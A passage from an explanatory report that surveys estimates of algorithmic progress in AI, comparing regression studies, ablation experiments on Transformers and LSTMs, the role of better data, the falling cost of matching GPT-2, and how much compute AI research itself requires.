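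Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used another measure of capability, the time horizon. The research organisation METR defines it as the time a person would need for tasks that a model completes with a given reliability. Epoch AI lists their estimate as threefold a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40. Their main argument, however, is that software progress may depend on compute. They assume that spending on compute also produces better algorithms, and note that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They conclude that time horizons must grow in proportion to compute, so slower growth in compute would slow the growth of time horizons. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute, models that complete month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.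 This result depends heavily on their assumption about compute and algorithms, which rules out rapid software progress without growth in compute.

In a 2026 Epoch AI essay on software progress, Ho reviewed these estimates and settled on tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, but warned that his estimate might change from day to day. He also questioned whether algorithms alone could improve so fast. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs do not look that different. He suspects that better training data explains much of the gap.

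| Source | Method | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Regression | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Slope from Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Fixed score | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| MIRI | Fixed score | 16-fold (median) | 2 to 200, around a judgement of 20 |
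| Whitfill and colleagues | Regression | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

It is fairly safe to conclude that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen several-fold a year, but not to give a more precise rate. The agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw on overlapping sets of models and often use the same estimates of training compute.

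### Separating compute from "secret sauce"

None of these estimates distinguishes methods that every developer shares from those that one company keeps to itself. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and adjusted the scores for lucky guesses. Their equation is

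log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y are ln(y ÷ (1 − y)), which is 0 at a score of 50%, 1 at about 73% and 2 at about 88%. This scale accounts for each further point being harder to gain as a score approaches 100%. The period effect is how much developers in general improved over time at the same compute. The developer effect is how much better one company does than small developers with the same compute in the same period. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

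Tenfold more compute adds 0.79, so dividing any other effect by 0.79 gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute. The shared gain between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, was 0.69. Matching a given score therefore took about 7.5 times less compute in the last period than in the first (10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 7.5). The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed fell roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the older threefold estimate.

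Developers differ by much more than that. A typical small developer would need about 60 times as much compute to match Microsoft and Nvidia, the most efficient developers. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose secrets people speculate about most, are too imprecise to show that they are more efficient than small developers. The evidence for proprietary techniques that improve efficiency is therefore strongest for companies that published small, efficient models.

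Even so, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute. They compare the highest-scoring models in their first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By their figures, GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much training compute. The base-10 logarithm of 5,000 is 3.7, so the extra compute adds 0.79 × 3.7, or 2.9. The 7.5-fold shared gain in efficiency adds only 0.79 × 0.88, or 0.7. The whole improvement in score, from 30.2% to 84.6%, equals 2.5 on the same scale, so compute alone more than accounts for it.

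They also compared two models that score about the same, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's much smaller Minitron 4B. Flan-UL2 was the first model from a major developer to pass 15%, and Minitron 4B passed the same mark with a fiftieth of the compute.

| Contribution to log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
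| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared progress is worth 0.7 in both columns. It seems minor in the first because frontier developers also use far more compute, which contributes much more. In the second column the score barely changes, so developers can use all their efficiency gains to reduce compute. Compute can therefore matter most at the frontier and efficiency below it, even though the underlying technology is the same.

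Below the frontier, the reduction in compute came in roughly equal parts from shared methods and from Nvidia's advantage over Google. If small developers are included, the compute needed to score 15% fell almost 8,000-fold. Some of this reduction may come from distillation, since Mertens and colleagues count access to good teacher models as part of a developer's advantage.

### Weak points in the frontier result

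The 5,000-fold increase is a poor measure of how fast frontier training compute grew. Llama 2 70B was the best model from its period in the dataset, but OpenAI had released GPT-4, a better model, four months earlier. A 5,000-fold increase between the releases of Llama 2 in July 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025 would mean that compute grew about 200-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate of about fourfold a year for notable models.

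If training compute grew fourfold a year, it would have grown about ninefold over those 19 months. With the slope of 0.79, this adds about 0.8 to the log-odds, slightly more than the 0.7 from shared progress. This rough calculation suggests that compute and software contributed similar amounts to the advance of the frontier, much as Epoch AI found for image recognition. Mertens and colleagues have better evidence for a different claim, that the performance gap between leading and ordinary models from about the same time comes mostly from differences in compute.

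OpenAI has not disclosed the compute behind GPT-4.5, so Mertens and colleagues took their figure, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, from a website that estimates undisclosed compute. They acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain, and they repeated the analysis without the 16 models for which they had used them. DeepSeek-V3 then had the top score, 73.2%. Compute accounted for 1.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3, and they concluded that scale still dominated.

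That check relies on a compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 that may be too high. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 6 × 10^25, whereas Scher quotes an Epoch AI estimate of only 3.8 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later version. The likely reason for the gap is that Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, so the formula overstates its compute if all the weights are counted. With the lower figure, compute would have grown about fivefold since Llama 2 rather than eightyfold, and at the same slope it would have contributed 0.5 rather than 1.5. Correcting the data would also change the slope, so 0.5 is not a reliable replacement, but the discrepancy means the check offers little reassurance.

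The slope also seems to vary with size. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers into two halves by size. A tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 among the smaller models but only 0.47 among the larger ones, where the shared gain over time was 0.80. At the larger models' slope, a 5,000-fold increase in compute would add 1.7, which is about twice the shared gain but no longer accounts for the whole improvement. Each half contains only 61 models, so these slopes are rough.

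The sample also contains fewer independent observations than the total of 809 suggests. About 770 of the models are built on 211 base models, and Mertens and colleagues gave each variant its base model's training data. They relied mainly on one test, but the mathematics test they used as a check gave broadly similar results, with a shared gain of 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. They also tested whether the slope had become steeper over time, as it would if new methods worked better at larger scale. The estimates rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the uncertainty was too large to distinguish this from no change.

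The data end in March 2025, when the public leaderboard that supplied most of the scores closed. The main analysis excludes ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies knew how much inference compute they used. When Mertens and colleagues included them, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though it remained the largest factor.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

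The claim that compute drives the frontier is hardest to defend for reasoning models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, less than six months after GPT-4.5, and it was clearly better. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, but GPT-5 probably used less. The Rosetta Stone team estimates that GPT-5 took about a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and performed at a similar level. Ho remarked in 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

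*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* scores GPT-4.5 at 2.09 on its scale and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, at 2.65. The 0.56 gap is about what the frontier usually gains in a year. Scores rise by an average of 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural log of training compute, so closing the gap through training compute alone would have taken e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168), or about 28, times as much. If GPT-5 used no more training compute than GPT-4.5, other changes had the same effect as at least a 28-fold increase.

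Part of that was inference compute, because GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 is not. Another part was post-training, which none of these studies measures well. Public figures for training compute mostly cover pre-training. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute for the vast majority of the models he studied, but names Grok 4 as an exception. If a study omits a large amount of post-training compute, its estimate of software progress will include gains that came from that compute. Epoch AI lists one estimate that early reasoning methods improved scores on science and mathematics tests by as much as using about ten times the training compute would have, but there is too little public data to establish a yearly trend.

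OpenAI may also have used its larger models to help train later ones. Ho thinks there is some chance that it partly distilled o3, a reasoning model that preceded GPT-5, from GPT-4.5. If so, the compute spent on GPT-4.5 contributed to its successors but isn't counted in their totals. GPT-5 is good evidence that frontier models can improve for a while without larger final training runs, but much weaker evidence that they can improve without more compute of any kind.

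### Do better developers use more compute?

Estimating software progress by regression has a more basic problem. The 2024 study of language models assumed that all developers have equally good software in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is false and that developers choose how much compute to use based partly on how good their algorithms are.

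To see why this matters, leave aside the size of the model and suppose that loss depends only on the amount of training data, D, and the year:

ln L = constant − β × ln D − β_year × (years since the start)

The rate of software progress is β_year ÷ β, the growth in data that one year of better methods replaces. If the developers with the best hidden methods also collect the most data, their good results will seem to come from the data, so the estimate of β will be too high and the estimate of software progress too low. But a company with excellent methods might instead succeed with modest amounts of data, while a weaker rival uses more data to make up for poor methods. Data will then seem less useful than they are, and the study will overstate software progress.

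Whitfill gives one reason to suspect that the growth rate is overstated. β is about 0.37 in experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 study. If the experiments are right and nothing else differs, the study overstated the growth rate about ninefold. The headline estimate of threefold a year is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10, and dividing that rate by nine would leave growth of about 13% a year. Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass because the two kinds of study differ in many ways, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their data.

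He also simulated the problem, using the real dates and dataset sizes but inventing the hidden differences in quality. He set true progress at 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when quality and data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much hidden variation he assumed.

Ho concedes that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his 2024 work. He still thinks software improves several-fold a year, partly because quite different methods support that conclusion. He also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which does far better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test, although both models were trained with about the same amount of compute. He puts the implied rate of improvement at 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

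The objection affects the later studies to different degrees. The Rosetta Stone team estimated k only from models trained with the same methods, which avoided much of the bias in the slope but meant relying on 12 models from one company. Mertens and colleagues removed lasting differences between companies, but not the differences between one company's models, which were up to 41-fold even with the extremes left out. If a company tends to save its best methods for its largest training runs, their regression will attribute some of those methods' benefit to compute.

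More data of the same kind would not solve this, because developers choose each new model's compute and methods together. Whitfill suggests that researchers could either look for an event that changed how much compute developers had without changing the quality of their algorithms, or run experiments in which they set the compute and the algorithms themselves.

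## Experiments that test algorithms one at a time

Researchers usually test individual algorithms by ablation. They take a working design, replace one innovation with its predecessor, train the model again and measure how many times as much compute the older version needs to reach the same loss. That factor is the innovation's compute-equivalent gain.

Two older tests compared whole systems rather than parts. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold reduction in the computing power needed for image recognition, for the years 2012 to 2019, combines the effects of every change and doesn't show which ones mattered. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the LessWrong user hippke found that on a 486 desktop processor from 1994, the modern chess program Stockfish plays as well as Deep Blue did. Hippke estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed by two orders of magnitude, equivalent to about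 ten years of hardware progress. This estimate covers only the computing power needed to play, not what developers used to write and tune the program. Chess programs that use neural networks did worse than classical ones when hippke moved them to slow machines, so the best algorithm for a fast computer is not always the best for a slow one.

### Small parts and small gains

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a language model with only 3.6 million weights. They swapped one component at a time, retuned the size of the training steps for each version, and compared how much compute each version needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

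| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

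Normalisation rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a workable range. The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the weights, and the learning-rate schedule sets how large the adjustments are at each stage. Position encoding gives the model the order of the words, and the activation function is the simple formula each unit applies to its input.

These gains do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues returned four components to their older forms at once, multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but they measured only a 1.33-fold loss. When they compared the modern design with its predecessor, the LSTM, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but they measured 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because nothing around it fits. Likewise, removing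 one part from a design tuned around it can exaggerate its contribution. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain, though. These measurements come from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs give 2.7-fold instead of 1.33-fold and 5.9-fold instead of 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: about 2-fold for "mixture of experts" designs, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to only about 76-fold. The 2024 regression study of language models implied a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

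### An advantage that grows with compute

Their explanation is mostly that one innovation, the Transformer, becomes more valuable as models get bigger. Before 2017, the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one word at a time and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. A Transformer can instead use any earlier word directly when it processes each word, and it can process a whole training passage at once.

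Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and fitted a scaling law to the best results:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, 1.9 is the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. Cutting the removable loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes

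(3.4 ÷ 2.5)^(1 ÷ 0.093) ≈ 27 times as much compute for the Transformer

(3.4 ÷ 2.5)^(1 ÷ 0.067) ≈ 98 times as much compute for the LSTM

The Transformer's advantage should therefore grow about 3.6-fold between those two levels. Gundlach and colleagues found that it grew from 7.9 to 29, or about 3.7-fold.

The smaller components, by contrast, had little effect on the exponent. It was 0.089 for a Transformer with the older parts, almost the same as for the modern one, and changing the optimiser made little difference either. These innovations therefore save roughly the same fraction of compute at every size. Several earlier studies also found that a network's design barely affects the exponent, though one on speech found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs.

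### Rebuilding the historical gain

The other scale-dependent innovation is a better way to divide a compute budget between model size (the number of weights) and the amount of training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into size. Under their formulas, ten times the compute called for about 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the two should grow equally, to about 3.2 times as much of each for the same tenfold increase. This change is known as Chinchilla rebalancing, after their model, Chinchilla.

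Following Kaplan and colleagues' older advice wastes more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that rebalancing reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. Their formula gives a reduction of about 46-fold at 10^25 FLOP. Nobody knows how many developers followed the older advice, so the historical saving could have been smaller.

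At the 2023 budget, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan's ratio cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. The smaller components and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their weights for each token, contribute another factor of 2.6. Multiplying the three factors gives about 3,360, allowing for rounding. To divide the credit between factors that multiply, one adds their logarithms, so each factor of ten counts as one unit.

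| Innovation | Factor | Base-10 logarithm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations therefore account for (2.55 + 0.57) ÷ 3.53, or 88%, of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The regression estimate of 22,000-fold is still 6.5 times larger than that total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers, untested innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the difference.

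Commentary on this work often quotes figures that have since changed. An earlier version reported a total gain of 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year, while the current version reports 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, uses the older yearly rate and cites a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP.

### Dividing credit between algorithms and compute

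Because the gain from an algorithm depends on scale, there is no single way to divide the credit between compute and algorithms. Suppose a developer with about 10^15 FLOP switches from an LSTM to a Transformer and also increases its compute 27-fold. On the measurements above, its effective compute relative to the LSTM grows by a factor of 27 × 29, or about 780.

If the developer adopts the new algorithm first, the algorithm brings a 7.9-fold gain and the extra compute then brings a further 99-fold gain. If it buys the compute first, the compute brings a 27-fold gain and the algorithm then brings a further 29-fold gain. The developer ends up with the same model either way, but on a logarithmic scale the algorithm accounts for 31% of the total gain in the first case and 51% in the second, because much of the gain depends on having both.

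Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the equation

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute and "min" means the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer also gets more compute. They also suggest a less restrictive explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers expected compute to grow, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that would use it, and with a fixed supply they might have looked for different ones. The choice between these explanations affects whether AI could keep improving without more hardware.

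Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues estimate efficiency gains for a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods every year but more compute. The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2-fold, which would count as no progress. Because the methods stay the same, the 63% growth comes entirely from the added compute. Progress measured against LSTMs can therefore be fast even when developers are not improving on the methods they already use.

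Historical gains from algorithms look much smaller for a developer with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms might have become only about 20 times as efficient. By their reckoning, Moore's law gives a 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years. A small developer could have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms, even while large developers gained thousands-fold from the same algorithms. A scale-dependent innovation can also look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small trial, so a developer without much compute may reject it.

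### How far the results extend

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, an older Nvidia model. Their LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the fitted line across about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in its slope become large over that distance. They tested the effect of making the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they held the line to its measured value at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they did not. The two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain in every case.

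The statistical error in the exponents is only about 0.001, but the settings used in training could introduce a much larger error. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent was much worse than AdamW for Transformers, until later work with better settings found only a small difference. Experiments on small models can also mislead. Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' mistake, which Chinchilla rebalancing corrected, partly to the small size of their models.

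The finding that Transformers gain more from scale is therefore much better supported than the figure of 352. Gundlach and colleagues measured the advantage growing within their range of sizes, and their extrapolated 77-fold advantage at 2017 budgets is near the 60-fold estimate from the 2024 regression. But their experiments include no innovations from after 2023 and no post-training, which leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. They also measure only how much arithmetic an innovation saves. Some innovations matter because they keep a long training run from failing or let thousands of chips work together, and an ablation on a tiny model captures little or none of that benefit.

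A second set of experiments supports the same conclusion but provides weaker evidence on scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests that Josephson, Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago ran on a smaller version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute a Transformer's attention step, together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. Part of that gain may not be a saving in operations, because FlashAttention speeds up training without changing the FLOP count.

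Josephson puts the Transformer's gain at 10-fold to 50-fold or more at large scale, and suggests that innovations dependent on scale account for perhaps 99% of the historical total. But his team trained models of only one size and relied on published work to judge which innovations need scale. Multi-query attention, one of their examples, reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers first tried it in 2019 on small models that had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew. It gave no training gain in the team's own test. Compute-equivalent gain can miss an innovation like this, but the example does not show that training gains themselves grow with scale.

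### Better data as the rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues trained and tested all their models on text from the same collection, so their experiments could not detect improvements in data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that such improvements explain most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now filter and rewrite the text and generate more of it artificially, often to prepare a model for particular tasks. Epoch AI reports that developers spend billions of dollars on data and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. This spending shows that developers value better data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

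Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, and a co-author have since tested this directly in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training recipe and one published text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using different combinations of the two. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's and the latest was that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest drew on the whole web, and its makers had trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, they compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

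At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by 12-fold and the newest recipe by 3.7-fold. Patel and his co-author call the two effects mostly independent, since adding them explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But by their figures, changing both cut compute by about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate savings would give. This resembles the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found between components.

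Their result may also apply only to small models and easy tests. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from much more and may do worse if aggressive filtering means repeating the same pages in training. One newer collection, which includes medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 web pages, probably because the tests favor everyday English. Most of the collections were also selected from the same archive of web pages, and better selection can improve results only to a limited extent. Patel and his co-author think better recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, an effect their small experiments could not measure.

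Distillation can produce even larger apparent gains, as DistilBERT did, but it saves computing power only when the teacher model already exists or serves several student models. Epoch AI notes that some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and artificial data still found very fast progress, so neither can fully explain it. Ho thinks the recent gains made with little extra training compute are easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence.

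The effects of data and algorithms are hard to separate in recent work. Millidge accepts that algorithms have begun to contribute more, and cites reinforcement learning, new attention designs and the Muon optimiser. But he attributes the success of reinforcement learning partly to better data, because a model has to give some good answers before training with rewards can make them more frequent.

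### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

Cunningham and colleagues write, without citing a source, that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The closest published record comes from nanochat, an open project by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. It tracks the cost of matching GPT-2's test scores rather than the training time needed to match its loss, and it includes the effect of better hardware.

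Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation of how far the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026, nanochat got a slightly higher average score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. The cost fell roughly 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. The $43,000 figure is somewhat uncertain, because Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* takes it from a Reddit thread and a description of the model posted online.

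By 5 February the record was 2.76 hours, according to nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*. At the same rental price, a run of that length would cost $66, about 1/650 of the original cost. Elapsed time had fallen only about 60-fold and chip-hours about 240-fold, so a factor near 700 makes sense only as a fall in cost.

Much of that fall came from hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* describes how Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 on eight H100s in 2024. This was 64 times cheaper than the original, which the article attributes mainly to newer chips. After that the hardware stayed the same. Willison's *nanochat* reports that the first version of nanochat, in October 2025, needed 12 hours to do slightly better than GPT-2. The drop from 24 hours to 2.76 is almost ninefold, though the projects did not use exactly the same target. Some of it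 came from less precise arithmetic, which H100s perform faster.

GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain any of this progress. The components that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a combined saving of only 1.33-fold, or 2.7-fold by their other measure. Better data, better settings and more efficient use of the chips probably account for much of the rest. Small models can therefore improve a good deal without a new design, but the conditions here were unusually favourable. Contributors to nanochat know exactly what score they need and can repeat a $70 run until they find settings that work, which no developer can do with a run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

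## Surveys and records of what AI research needs

Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to train models to learn whether an idea works. If each new algorithm takes large experiments, a developer short of chips will fall behind in software as well as hardware, and some of the progress usually credited to algorithms is also due to compute. If small experiments are enough, researchers almost anywhere can find better algorithms.

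### A catalogue of published innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier versions they were based on. He chose techniques the developers had used rather than ones other researchers often cite, and traced each to the paper that introduced it.

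He then estimated total operations and hardware capacity for each paper. Total operations are the FLOP used in the paper's experiments, which he calculated by adding up the training compute of every model, including those trained for ablations. Hardware capacity is the combined speed of the chips, in trillions of FLOP per second (TFLOP/s).

| Innovation | Year | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware capacity (TFLOP/s) |
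|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1,000 |
| PTD-P | 2021 | Negligible | 479,232 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | Unknown |

"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, reports training all its models on one machine with eight chips. The experiments would now take about 45 chip-hours and cost $90, at the chip speed, utilisation and price used earlier to estimate the cost of a training run.

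Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are more efficient ways of doing the same arithmetic, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that it still learns. Some of them still needed many chips. PTD-P is a method of dividing one training run among thousands of chips, and its developers tested it on the equivalent of about 1,500 Nvidia A100s.

Among the innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). The computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on the experiments behind a typical innovation nearly doubled annually. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware also used more operations, so part of the growth may reflect greater access to hardware rather than ideas becoming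 harder to test.

### What a cap on compute would have stopped

Barnett used the catalogue to ask what would have happened if governments had limited researchers' compute. He considered one cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 and another at the hardware equivalent of eight Nvidia H100s. Either would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

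However, the innovations that would have been possible under the caps are mostly older. By Barnett's figures, 18 of the 36 used less than 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a large training run, but none of those 18 is from 2024. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The result for hardware caps is even weaker evidence about recent work, because Barnett has no hardware figure for 13 innovations, including all eight from 2024. He projects that by 2028 the median innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

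Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing produced 88% of the historical gain in efficiency. A compute cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed the original Transformer experiments but prevented the Chinchilla ones, which took about 2,600 times as much compute. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, though, researchers under such a cap could have invented it without being able to use or even discover most of that advantage.

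The catalogue also leaves out failures. If one idea in ten works and every trial uses the same amount of compute, each success takes ten times the compute implied by its paper. Barnett therefore describes his figures as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The innovations could have been made with less, because researchers with fewer chips would have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner.

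He also counted only the first paper on most innovations, although other developers may want a larger test before they trust a result. One exception is "fill-in-the-middle" training, in which a model learns to supply a missing passage. The original research, published in 2022, used 6.55 × 10^22 FLOP. Two years later, DeepSeek used 8.64 × 10^22, about a third more, to check the method for itself. The catalogue contains no post-training methods and nothing that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret, so it may not represent the research that now matters most at the frontier.

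### Where research compute goes

Barnett's figures add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the published experiments behind all 36 innovations, or 15% of one 10^25 FLOP training run. Yet developers use several times as much compute for the rest of their research and development as for the final training runs.

| Developer and period | Research and development compute | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|
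| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 models | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% |

The OpenAI estimate starts from financial documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. These put the company's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which would make OpenAI's actual 2024 spending $2 billion on research compute and $5 billion in total. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced over about a year.

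Most of that cost was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give a cost of $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion. The 9.6% share is therefore very uncertain, but even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

Denain and Wu had better spending figures for the two Chinese companies, which disclosed them when they went public in January 2026, but they still had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share of their spending to final runs, since these companies can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax did, but Z.ai did not. MiniMax's figure also depends on its video model Hailuo 02, which probably accounted for about 40% of its spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's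 share falls to about 12%, although that is too low because the total still includes video research.

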